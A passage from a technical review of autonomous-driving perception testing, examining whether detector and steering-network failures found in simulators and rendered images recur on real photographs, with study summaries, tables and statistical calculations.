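Another measure in the same study is less encouraging: the share of sequences in which the average error changed by less than 0.1 between the real and simulated versions. This share rose from 84% to 90% for Chauffeur but fell from 74% to 39% for Autumn. The averages over all sequences hide such disagreement. For the Autumn network trained in the simulator, the average difference was 0.01 although 32% of the sequences differed by 0.1 or more, so differences in opposite directions must have cancelled out.

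Translation may not account for all of the improvement, since the old pairs came from public roads and the new ones from a simple indoor track. More importantly for recurrence, CycleGAN produced the translated images by imitating the simulator's look, so they may lack the artifacts that would make a detector fail on a rendered image. The experiment therefore supports using translation to compare styles, but it does not show that a failure on a rendered image would recur on a photograph.

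### From errors on single images to driving failures

Testing a network on stored images and testing the car it drives can give different verdicts. For a steering network, the usual image-level measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the network's angle f(x) and the human driver's angle y over n images:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - f(x_i)|$$

Haq and colleagues counted an average error above 0.1 as a failure. In many of their simulated drives, the car left its lane although the average stayed below that limit. They explained this as small errors adding up. This can happen quickly on the model car's track. If the car points 5 degrees away from the direction of the road and the network never corrects it, the car drifts 9 centimetres sideways per metre. Starting from the middle of the track, it reaches the edge after 3 metres, or about two seconds, without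 any single large error.

Stocco and colleagues suspected that averaging the error over a whole lap was also to blame. A lap takes about eight seconds, or 168 images. If the error is 0.02 for the first five seconds and 0.2 for the last three, the average is below 0.09 and the lap passes. They instead averaged only over the three seconds before the car left the road. For each image, they took the correct steering angle to be the human driver's angle in the most similar-looking training image from the same part of the track.

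| Network and car | Failed drives with a large image error | Normal drives with a large image error |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Autumn, real | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Chauffeur, real | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

One row of the published table lists 16 failed drives for the last network, but the table's totals and the text both imply 18. When the team averaged the image errors over whole drives, as Haq and colleagues had done, the errors revealed only 16 of the 36 simulated failures, instead of 34.

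In these results, errors on single images predict driving failures well, but the test was easy. Every failed drive had corrupted images and every normal drive had clean ones, so a measure that merely detected corruption would have scored just as well. The 18 normal drives for each network also came from a single lap. The team could pick the right three seconds only because they knew where the car had left the road, which an engineer with a folder of failed images would not know.

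The nine false warnings on the real car show that a large error can be harmless. Stocco and colleagues examined the four from Autumn. In one, the human driver had corrected the car's path after a bend, but the network steered straight on. In others, the network turned harder than the human in a right-hand bend, or began to turn left a few images earlier. These were differences in driving style, and the car stayed on the road.

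The same reasoning applies to object detectors. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres between images if its camera takes 20 per second. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image and finds her in the next, the miss may barely affect the planning module, especially if the software keeps track of objects from earlier images. If the detector misses her for a whole second, as Apollo missed the dummy in the GoMentum collision, the car covers 14 metres without reacting.

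Small detection errors do the most damage when they all point in the same direction, because random errors of the same size would partly cancel out. Suppose a car estimates the distance to a van from the height of its bounding box, and the detector always draws the box 20% too short. The IoU is 0.8, so every image passes the usual threshold of 0.5. But a van 20 metres away appears to be 25 metres away, and the car brakes late every time.

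A safe drive or a crash on a real road therefore doesn't show whether the detector missed an object. To find out whether a detector failure recurs, a team has to compare the detector's bounding boxes.

### Four test modes

The most informative of the three studies for engineers who train on real images is the latest. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same driving software in four modes, which replace the simulator piece by piece:

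| Mode | Car | Sensor images |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Simulated | Rendered |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Rendered from the real car's position |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with rendered obstacles pasted in |
| Real world | Real | Real |

Four infrared cameras tracked the car 100 times per second so the simulator could draw each image from the right position. The first system tested was a DAVE-2 steering network that the team trained on nearly 180,000 real camera images. Unlike in *Mind the Gap!*, the same trained network drove in every mode. The second system was modular. It grouped depth measurements into obstacles and planned a path around them.

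The team set up three scenes. The easy one had two obstacles on straight stretches, and the hard one had an obstacle in a bend and another just after it. The third was in a different room, with a new track and a background that the steering network had not been trained on. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and scene | Real world | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
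|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Steering network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Steering network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

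Pure simulation was misleading here. The one combination that failed in simulation had no failures in five real runs, so the recurrence rate was zero. The five combinations that passed in simulation had 7 failures in 24 real runs. An engineer who ran real tests only where the simulation had failed would have missed all seven.

In the hard scene, the steering network failed every time with the vehicle in the loop, even though the real car was moving on the real floor. The simulator's physics therefore cannot explain the failures, and the rendered images are the likely cause. When the team switched to real images with rendered obstacles, the failures disappeared. This is the clearest case in the three studies of a network trained on photographs that failed only because of a simulator's rendering. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that their simulator is not fully photorealistic and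 may have exaggerated the gap.

To measure the physics separately, they sent identical commands to the simulated and the real car. In left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres and the simulated car's was 0.81 metres smaller. In right turns, the difference was only 0.16 metres. The vehicle-in-the-loop runs matched the real ones almost perfectly, as expected, since both used the same physical car.

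The team removed perception from the modular system and gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs of the hard scene then succeeded, compared with four of eight before. The failures had come from perception, and the simulator's idealised depth data had hidden them. The Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths, which is the largest gap between them when both are followed in order from start to finish, also fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The team could not repeat this test with the steering network because it has no separate perception module.

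### Whether only mixed reality reproduced the failures

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that only mixed reality replicated the real system failures. Mixed reality matched the real failure count in all six rows of the table, but real failures occurred in only two, so the evidence that no other method replicated them comes from those two rows.

The study has no vehicle-in-the-loop runs in the new room. That mode would probably have missed the failures there, since its images come from the same renderer as those of the pure simulation. In the hard scene, the modular system failed in two of eight vehicle-in-the-loop runs and four of eight real runs. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 30% of the time. The failure locations are better evidence of a difference, because the mixed-reality car hit an obstacle at the same place as the real car, while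 the vehicle-in-the-loop car failed at a different one.

The car failed in four of eight runs in both mixed reality and reality. With so few runs, the 95% interval for each true failure rate is about 16% to 84%, so the experiment could have missed a large difference between the two. The runs also repeated three obstacle layouts with one car.

Mixed reality succeeded in the new room partly because its images contain the room's background as a real camera recorded it, and that unfamiliar background made the steering network leave the lane. Only the obstacles were rendered, and the car never hit them in that room. The result confirms that real images of the room make the network fail, which the real runs had already shown. It does not show whether a failure on a fully rendered image would recur on a real one. Mixed reality also needs a physical car in a physical place, so it cannot replace a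 search through thousands of rendered scenes, but a team could use it to recheck the failures that such a search finds.

A team could run a camera detector on mixed images without much extra work. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a platform that combines CARLA scenarios with physical robots carrying cameras, lidar and radar, and that stores the sensor data. Scoring the detector would need care, because the pasted obstacles are not always in the right place. Lambertenghi and colleagues drew boxes by hand around real obstacles and their rendered copies. With one obstacle 1.2 metres ahead, the boxes had an IoU of 0.90. With two obstacles side by side at the same distance, it was 0.42, and at 1.6 metres it was 0.29. In the last two cases, a detector that drew a perfect box around the copy would still be scored as missing the real obstacle at an IoU threshold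 of 0.5.

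## Real photographs matched to simulated scenes

Research groups and companies have recorded and labelled large collections of street scenes, so photographs of the kind of scene where the detector fails in simulation may already exist. An engineer who finds enough of these photographs can run the detector on them and see whether it fails there too.

Two papers by overlapping teams present the best-developed method for finding real photographs that match simulated scenes, but the teams did not run a detector on the photographs they retrieved. Other researchers ran detectors on real and simulated images of similar scenes, but they compared average scores or score distributions and did not count how many individual simulated failures recurred in the real images.

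### A Scenic program as a search query

A Scenic program normally generates scenes. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the program to search labelled photographs. A photograph matches if the program could have generated the labelled scene. An engineer would write a Scenic program describing the simulated scenes in which the detector failed, collect the matching photographs and test the detector on them.

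The search uses only the labels, not the pixels, so it can retrieve lidar scans as well as photographs. A label lists the objects in the scene with at least their position, heading and type, and a map supplies the outlines of roads, lanes and intersections.

The simplest definition of a match would be that the program generates exactly this label with a probability above zero. That is too strict, because a program may set a car's colour when the data set doesn't record colours, and a photograph may show a third car when the program describes only two. Kim and colleagues therefore used a looser definition. Let a label $l$ consist of objects $O$, features $F$ and a function $s$ that gives the value of each feature for each object. Let $[\![P]\!]$ be the set of all labels that program $P$ can generate. Then $l$ matches $P$ if there is a label $l' = (O', F', s')$ in $[\![P]\!]$ and a mapping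 $C$ from $O'$ to $O$ such that

$$s'(o', f) = s(C(o'), f) \quad \text{for every object } o' \in O' \text{ and every feature } f \in F \cap F'$$

The mapping $C$ assigns each object in the program to a different object in the photograph. Leftover objects in the photograph do not affect the match, and neither do features recorded for only the program or only the photograph. The match also does not depend on how likely the program is to generate the scene. If a program puts the next car 5 metres ahead in 99% of its scenes and 40 metres ahead in the other 1%, photographs showing either distance match equally well.

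### Checking one feature at a time

The paper's main example is a program for a car that is 4 to 10 metres ahead. Its central lines are, slightly simplified:

```
ego = Car on road
other = Car ahead of ego by Range(4, 10)
```

Another line requires the second car not to be in an intersection. To compare a label with the program, the algorithm translates the program into formulas and passes them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, software that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. One large formula for the whole program would soon be too complex to solve, so the algorithm checks one feature at a time, starting with those that don't depend on any others.

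Suppose that a label puts the camera car at (100, 50), in metres, facing north on a straight northbound road, and another car at (100, 57), also facing north. Measuring from centre to centre for simplicity, the checks are:

| Feature | Question for the solver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera car's position | Is (100, 50) inside one of the triangles that make up the road? | Yes |
| Camera car's heading | Does the road run north at (100, 50)? | Yes |
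| Other car's position | Is there a distance d from 4 to 10 for which (100, 57) = (100, 50 + d)? | Yes, d = 7 |
| Other car's heading | Can the program make this car face north at (100, 57)? | Yes |
| Final requirement | Is (100, 57) outside every intersection? | Yes |

After each successful check, the algorithm replaces the feature with its labelled value, so the third check has only one unknown, d. If the other car were at (100, 62), d would have to be 12 and the solver would find no solution. The algorithm would then try the next car in the label, and reject the photograph if none worked.

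Trying every assignment becomes slow in busy scenes. If a photograph shows 20 cars and the program describes three besides the camera car, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible assignments. The algorithm skips any assignment that begins with a failed combination, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of objects.

Taken literally, the second check requires the car to face exactly along the road, so a real car that is two degrees off would fail. The programs in Kim and colleagues' experiment therefore let cars deviate by up to 15 degrees from the road's direction, and one of them also lets a car be up to a metre to the side. An engineer would have to loosen a program written for a simulator in the same way, and the amount of loosening determines which photographs count as the same type of scene.

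### The test on 700 photographs

Kim and colleagues tested the search on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives with labels and maps, using images from Boston. They removed images with more than four objects, because people might overlook hidden ones, and randomly selected 700 of the rest. Three people searched the 700 images by hand for five scenarios. The human result included only images that all three picked.

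| Scenario | Picked by all three people | Found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection, facing the camera car or crossing its path | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles in an intersection, travelling across the camera car's path | 5 | 7 |
| Camera car driving against traffic, another vehicle within 10 metres | 0 | 2 |
| Two-lane road with two vehicles in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the lane to the right | 0 | 0 |

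The algorithm found all 49 images that the three people had agreed on, plus 20 others. On inspection, 12 of the 20 were correct matches that the human search had missed. The other eight, all in the pedestrian scenario, were wrong because nuScenes had the wrong position for the pedestrian. In one case, the label put someone in the intersection who was standing on the pavement beside it. Of the algorithm's 69 matches, 61 (88%) were correct.

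The comparison slightly favours the algorithm, because an image was dropped from the human result if even one of the three people overlooked it. The search took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario, so at least 68 minutes for all five, while a person needed about an hour. At this scale, the algorithm mainly saves people a tedious job.

Kim and colleagues say that the search is the time-consuming part and that testing a perception model on the retrieved images is straightforward. Their experiment shows that the search finds the right kind of photograph when the labels are correct. They did not run a model, so the experiment provides no recurrence rate.

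### Searching video

A single image cannot show a lane change, so *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to video. In its main example, a car follows its lane and changes lanes when it comes within a certain distance of a stationary car. The program picks that distance at random from 1 to 15 metres.

The algorithm translates each road user's behaviour into a state machine, a set of states with conditions for moving between them. Here the states are "follow lane" and "change lane", and the condition is the distance to the stationary car. A state can contain a smaller state machine, so complicated behaviours can be built up from simple ones. The labels do not record which distance the program would have drawn, so whenever the real distance is between 1 and 15 metres, the algorithm accepts both states. The paper works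 through five time steps:

| Time step | Distance (m) | Labelled behaviour | Behaviours the program allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | Follow lane | Follow lane |
| 1 | 14.0 | Follow lane | Follow lane or change lane |
| 2 | 10.0 | Change lane | Follow lane or change lane |
| 3 | 6.0 | Change lane | Follow lane or change lane |
| 4 | 1.4 | Follow lane | Follow lane or change lane |

The clip matches because the labelled behaviour is allowed at every step. A car that never changed lanes would also match, as long as it stayed more than a metre from the stationary car. The user chooses how many consecutive steps must match, and if the number is too small, the search returns clips that fit only briefly.

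The researchers watched 400 nuScenes clips of 20 seconds each to find real examples of four scenarios, and added random clips that did not match. The accuracy test used only 20 clips, five per scenario. They compared the algorithm with two vision-language models, which answer written questions about images and video.

| Scenario | Algorithm | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes to avoid a stationary car | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
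| Waiting for an oncoming car, then turning left | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Passing a pedestrian who is walking in the lane | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Yielding to another car, then turning right | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All clips | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The algorithm beat GPT-4o by four clips, which could easily be luck. The models also had a harder task, since they had to find the right road users in the pixels and return an image of each, while the algorithm started from labels. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

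The algorithm's four errors again came from the labels. The nuScenes data have no labels for behaviours such as "turn left", so the researchers used a neural network to predict them. In one clip, the predicted behaviour switched from a left turn to a right turn, although the car only turned left. The 2025 paper also stops at retrieving the clips. Kim and colleagues present testing a perception, prediction or planning system on them as the next step.

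### How many photographs a full test needs

To complete the step, an engineer would have to run the detector on photographs that match the simulated failures and on photographs that match the simulated passes, then compare the two failure rates. Searching for these photographs requires two programs, one describing scenes where the detector tends to fail and one describing scenes where it tends to pass. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, the follow-up study in GTA V, offers a way to write them. For each scenario, the study used 950 game images to derive rules that separate the detector's failures from its successes, and another 950 to test the rules. Adding the rules to the Scenic programs produced both descriptions, which a search could use.

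Suppose that the detector really fails on 30% of photographs that match the failures and 10% of those that match the passes. The usual formula for the number of photographs needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, n is 62. A more cautious version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives 72. If the rates were 30% and 20%, n would rise to 294.

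None of the five scenarios in the 2021 experiment produced 62 correct matches. At the rates observed there, this is how many photographs an engineer would have to search:

| Scenario | Correct matches in 700 images | Images to search for 62 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 50 | About 870 |
| Two vehicles crossing in an intersection | 7 | About 6,200 |
| Driving against traffic | 2 | About 21,700 |
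| Two vehicles in each direction | 2 | About 21,700 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | Probably more than 14,500 |

The larger numbers are rough because two matches in 700 are compatible with a true rate that would require anywhere from 6,000 to 180,000 images. The engineer also needs 62 photographs that match the simulated passes. With only seven photographs in each group, an exact test would detect the difference between 30% and 10% less than 2% of the time.

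Wrong labels further increase the number of photographs needed. If 8 of 58 retrieved photographs do not show the scenario and fail at the ordinary rate of 10%, the group's measured failure rate falls from 30% to about 27%. The engineer then needs about 80 photographs per group instead of 62.

The formula also assumes that the photographs are independent, but frames from the same drive are not. Each nuScenes clip has 40 labelled frames, half a second apart, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss her in the next. If each clip contributes ten matching frames and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.5, the engineer needs 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as many frames, or 341 per group, from about 35 clips. Counting each clip as one observation is simpler and safer.

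These numbers are small compared with the cost of track tests. Photographs of common scenes already exist, and a detector can process a few hundred of them in minutes. Photographs are scarce for the dangerous scenes that engineers most want to check, such as a car cutting in. Kim and colleagues suggest that when a search returns nothing, a team can at least learn which scenes to record.

### What labels leave out

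In the 2021 experiment, the search used only position, heading and type of object. A photograph taken at noon in clear weather would therefore match a program for a rainy midnight. The definition would take weather and time of day into account if the labels included them, but labels rarely include many other properties, such as the colour and model of each car, the direction of the light, reflections, dirt on the lens, and how the camera sets its exposure.

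These omissions can hide the recurrence of failures found in a game engine. In the GTA V scene where a detector reported one car as three, precision depended heavily on the car's model and colour. A search with nuScenes labels would retrieve nearby cars of every model and colour, and the detector might handle most of them well. The engineer would then find a low recurrence rate even if the detector did fail on real cars of that model.

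Matching can also overcount recurrences. Because the definition ignores extra objects, a program with one car ahead also matches a photograph in which a cyclist hides half of that car. If the detector misses the car because of the cyclist, the engineer would count a recurrence unrelated to the simulated failure. Comparing against photographs that match simulated passes helps only if hidden cars are equally common in both groups.

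Many of these mismatches are easy to correct after the search. In an afternoon, someone can note the colour, model and visibility of the relevant car in a hundred retrieved photographs, and the analysis can then compare only images that match on these features. However, each added condition leaves fewer photographs to analyse.

### Detectors on roughly matched scenes

The study closest to the missing step is from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024) used video from a fixed camera at an intersection in Eindhoven and rebuilt the intersection in Unity. They ran two versions of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector trained on ordinary photographs, on both the real video and the simulation.

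They labelled 60 real frames for each of four conditions and generated 1,000 simulated frames to go with them. The match covers the place, the weather and the light, but not the traffic, because the software scattered vehicles along the lanes at random. They accepted a box at an IoU of only 0.25, to focus on whether the detector found a vehicle at all. For the larger version of YOLOv8, the results were:

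| Condition | Vehicles missed, real | Vehicles missed, simulated | Average precision, real | Average precision, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 18% | 20% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Daylight, rain | 16% | 20% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night | 22% | 37% | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 35% | 33% | 0.61 | 0.59 |

In simulation, the detector did badly in the dark, and rain seemed to make no difference. In the real video, the detector had trouble only in scenes that were both dark and wet. Darkness alone did little harm, so the simulated failure in dark, dry scenes largely did not recur.

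Fokkinga and colleagues also noticed that, in both sets, the detector repeatedly labelled vehicles in the top corners of the image as aeroplanes and often missed distant cars, especially in simulation. They did not count these mistakes. One failure was specific to the simulated images, where the detector often missed trucks or took them for cars.

The results come from one camera at one intersection, and the 60 frames, taken from a 15-minute video, may show some vehicles more than once. Fokkinga and colleagues describe a much larger comparison with a similar disagreement. Detectors did best in clear weather on SHIFT, a synthetic driving data set, but did best under overcast skies on BDD100K, a large set of real driving images.

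Two 2026 studies apply the same logic to images that do not come from a game engine. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) created 5,453 aerial images with an image generator and tested nine combinations of detector and real training set on them. Urban scenes scored below average in all nine tests and industrial scenes in seven. They then collected and labelled real aerial images of Miami, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Adding these to the training data raised average precision on the generated images by up to 13 points. Running the original detectors on the real Miami images and on real images of scene types that had scored well would have shown more directly whether the weakness exists in reality.

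*ReactBench-AD* (2026) includes a check on real scenes, but it tests driving models, which choose a path for the car, rather than detectors. Its researchers inserted obstacles into real camera images, and many models did not react. To check whether poor insertion explained this, they ran a standard object detector, which found the inserted object in 99.3% of the images where it was visible. They also tested the models on recordings with a real stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the data on the test car's own motion. The models that use a single image failed to brake there too. An engineer could test a detector's failures in the same order, first using an independent detector to check whether the rendered object is recognisable, then testing on real examples.

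### Matching objects by the layout around them

In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) matched individual objects rather than whole scenes. They used a 1:6 scale car that drives between 3.8-centimetre red and green cones in a laboratory and a hallway, and built simulated copies of both places.

For each cone, they cut out a patch of 120 by 120 pixels centered on it and looked only at the true boxes inside. Two patches are similar if the area covered by boxes in both, divided by the area covered by boxes in either, is at least 0.8. This is the IoU formula, applied to two true layouts instead of a true box and a predicted one. A patch with a single box of 40 by 40 pixels is similar to one with a box of 36 by 36 (0.81), but not to one with a box of 35 by 35 (0.77). A second cone next to the first in only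 one of the patches also lowers the similarity.

Each cone then has a group of similar real cones and a group of similar simulated ones. The researchers ran the detector on both groups and compared its IoU values using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of values has to shift to turn into the other. For two groups of equal size n, sort both and average the differences:

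$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}|$$

Suppose the detector misses one of four real cones and draws good boxes around the other three, with IoUs of 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, while all four simulated cones get an IoU of 0.6. Both groups average 0.6, so comparing averages would show no difference, but the Wasserstein distance between the groups is 0.3.

Elmquist and colleagues trained one version of YOLOv5, an earlier relative of YOLOv8, only on real images and another only on simulated ones. The detector trained on simulated images behaved very differently on real cones than on simulated ones. The detector trained on real images behaved almost the same on both, with a difference no larger than between two sets of real images. This is encouraging for engineers who train on photographs, but the test used small plastic cones in a laboratory that the researchers had carefully reproduced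 in simulation.

The method also measures how much of one data set has a counterpart in the other. Even with the laboratory images, which the researchers had recreated frame by frame, only about half of the cones in one set had a similar cone in the other. When they compared the laboratory with the hallway, the share for green cones fell below 20% in some cases. Cones in complicated arrangements were the least likely to have a counterpart. Detectors often miss objects that overlap or crowd together, so the comparison may leave out many failures.

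A small distance is also weak evidence that failures recur. Suppose the detector finds every real cone with an IoU of 0.8, and does the same in simulation except that it misses 2% of the cones. The distance is only 0.016, but none of the simulated failures recur. The data would allow a better test, because each cone has its own group of similar cones. One could check how often the detector misses real cones in the layouts it often misses in simulation. The paper does not report those counts.

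The study does give a reason to compare groups of similar cases rather than single ones. The researchers rendered the same laboratory drive twice, moving the camera by about a centimetre and turning it by about a degree. The two sets of images were almost the same, but the detector's results differed more when compared cone by cone than when compared across groups of similar cones. A failure on a single image can therefore disappear with a tiny movement of the camera, whether the image is real or rendered.

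### A simulator vendor's comparisons

Parallel Domain sells a simulator that builds 3D copies of real places from camera recordings, and has published two comparisons of its own. For *Signs of Trust* (2025), the company trained a detector on real photographs of traffic signs and measured its mean average precision (average precision averaged over the types of sign) on real and simulated images. The detector scored 0.643 on real images and 0.631 on simulated ones, which the company presents as evidence that results in the simulator carry over to real images.

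The close agreement comes partly from errors that cancel out. The simulated score was 7% lower than the real one for stop signs, 7% higher for speed-limit signs and 14% lower for small signs. The gap between the easiest and hardest sign types was 12 points in real images and less than 3 in simulation. The company also says the detector failed in similar ways on both, missing signs that were partly hidden, at a sharp angle or far away. It supports this with example pictures and gives no counts.

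Parallel Domain's *Protecting our Most Vulnerable* (2025) compares three pedestrian detectors on 245 real frames from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded by Waymo's test cars, and on simulated frames from eight locations. Averaged over three measures of accuracy, the gaps were 3, 7 and 10 points. The simulated scenes had no traffic besides the test car, and the company acknowledges that the real and simulated sets do not match exactly.

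Neither comparison links a simulated failure to a real image, so neither can show how often simulated failures recur on real images. Parallel Domain says it is working on a pairwise comparison that matches time of day, pedestrian density and location.

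## Paired real and rendered images

A detector can have the same average accuracy on real and rendered images and still fail on different objects. Suppose 100 cars each appear in a photograph and in a rendered image of the same scene. The detector misses 20 cars in the photographs and 20 in the rendered images, so its recall is 80% on both. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, we would expect the detector to miss 20% of the same 20 cars, or four cars, in both. If every failure in the rendered images recurs in the photographs, it misses all 20 in both.

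| Cars missed in both | Recurrence rate | Real failure rate of cars found in the rendered images | Cars with the same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 68 of 100 |
| 12 | 60% | 10% | 84 of 100 |
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 100 of 100 |

Researchers often report only the last column, the agreement. It looks high even when the simulator is useless for predicting failures, because most cars are easy and the detector finds them both times. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

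$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which is 0.68 in this example. The three rows have kappas of 0, 0.5 and 1.

Four shared misses is too low a baseline if some cars are harder to detect than others. Suppose that 25 of the 100 cars are far away, and that the detector misses 15 of these and five of the 75 nearby cars, both in the photographs and in the rendered images. Even if the misses within each group are random, about nine cars will be missed in both sets of images. An engineer who counts nine shared misses has learned only that distant cars are hard to detect. A fair count compares cars of similar distance and visibility.

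Paired images can supply this count, but the matched photographs in the previous section cannot, because they show a different car from the one in the rendered image.

### Photographs that copy rendered scenes

The most direct test is to rebuild simulated failures in a real room, as *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) did. Its tool renders an object in many positions and settings and records where a vision model goes wrong. The tool uses Blender, an open-source 3D graphics program, rather than a game engine. A scene with a complex background took about 15 seconds to render, far longer than a game can spend on an image.

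They tested ResNet-18, an image classifier that gives one label to a whole image and draws no boxes. It was trained on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and correctly labels 69.8% of that collection's validation images.

For the physical test, the team built a 3D copy of a small studio, taking its shape and materials from reference pictures and its lighting from a panoramic light recording. Some of the household objects came from a public set with ready-made 3D models. The team bought and scanned others, then adjusted the surfaces by hand because scanning handles shiny materials badly. The search varied each object's position and orientation. For every object, the team chose five renderings the classifier had labelled correctly and five it had labelled wrongly. They placed the real object in the studio and photographed it with an iPhone, using an app that showed the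 rendering as a translucent guide over the camera view.

The classifier was right both times or wrong both times in 85% of the pairs. Since half of the renderings were failures, this figure says a good deal about recurrence. Let $r$ be the recurrence rate and $f$ the real failure rate of the renderings that the classifier had labelled correctly. Then

$$\frac{r + (1 - f)}{2} = 0.85, \quad \text{so} \quad r - f = 0.70$$

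Between 70% and 100% of the detector's failures on rendered images must recur on the paired real images. Whatever the exact rate, the detector's failure rate is 70 percentage points lower on real images whose rendered versions it passed. No other study with paired images gives such strong evidence that failures on rendered images recur on real ones.

Leclerc and colleagues do not give the total number of objects or photographs in the text, and they show the rates for single objects only in a chart. Each object had only five failing renderings, so its recurrence rate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. They also do not explain how they picked the five from all the failures the search found. If they favoured clear-cut failures, a random failure would recur less often than the ones they picked.

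Results were less reliable for metal objects, such as the hammer and the drill, than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. The team suspects that more careful surface settings would help. Cars are mostly painted metal and glass, so results for them would probably be closer to those for the hammer than to those for the mug.

The bowl and the mug show that average accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction from the 100-car example. On a plain white background, the classifier recognised the rendered bowl in 17.5% of images and the rendered mug in 13.4%, compared with 84% and 42% on ImageNet's photographs of bowls and mugs. Both objects did well in the paired test, although these averages would have made the renderings look untrustworthy. ImageNet shows different objects in different places, and that difference in content is weak evidence of whether a particular failure will recur.

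The tool can also test object detectors, but the team ran the physical test only on the classifier. A single object on a studio floor does not represent a crowded street, where a detector has to find small, partly hidden objects.

Sorokin and Friedl (2026) used the same design inside a car in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*. They tested vision-language models that describe the cabin, for example whether the driver wears a seat belt. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines the scenes that scored worst, changed the seat belt, the luggage, the driver's pose and the light. It found failures up to ten times as often as random generation did. The researchers also set out to compare the models' answers on rendered failures with those on real reconstructions of the same scenes.

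In such a comparison, the recurrence rate can't be calculated from the share of pairs with the same outcome alone, because it also depends on how many of the renderings were failures. Suppose the outcomes agree in 90 of 100 pairs. If all 100 renderings were failures, the recurrence rate is 90%, but there are no passing scenes for comparison. If only 20 were failures, the rate could be as low as 50%, because all ten disagreements could be failures that did not recur on the real images. The models also return words instead of boxes, so the study is only loosely relevant to detectors.

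### Renderings that copy real footage

Copying real scenes into a game engine takes less work than the reverse, because the photographs already exist. In 2016, Gaidon and colleagues rebuilt five videos from KITTI, the benchmark of recorded road scenes, in the game engine Unity. They called the set Virtual KITTI and its copies "clones". According to Fokkinga and colleagues, the TNO team, Gaidon's group calibrated the clones with measurements from the real drives, generated versions in other light and weather, and used the engine to generate the labels. The group then ran tracking software, which follows each object from frame to frame, on the real and cloned videos. The software was trained on real data and scored similarly on both. Virtual KITTI 2 followed in 2020 with more realistic images, and the gap in tracking scores remained small.

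Those scores are averages over whole videos, so they leave the question of shared failures open. The TNO team's own experiment goes further, because it used an object detector and compared it frame by frame. Besides the Eindhoven intersection, where the simulated traffic was random and formed no pairs with the real frames, they ran YOLOv8 on the five KITTI videos and their clones in Virtual KITTI 2. The detector had learned from COCO, a general collection of photographs. The videos are ordinary drives, and nobody chose them because detectors fail on them. For the larger version of YOLOv8, the published counts give these results:

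| Scene | Frames | Average precision, real | Average precision, clone | Vehicles missed, real | Vehicles missed, clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded urban area | 447 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 12% | 32% |
| Urban road and busy intersection | 223 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% | 33% |
| Busy intersection, camera mostly still | 270 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 21% | 20% |
| Forest road | 339 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 8% | 6% |
| Motorway | 837 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 21% | 33% |

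The same scenes were easy or hard in the clones and in the real images. The forest road was the easiest in both, and the urban road with the intersection was the hardest.

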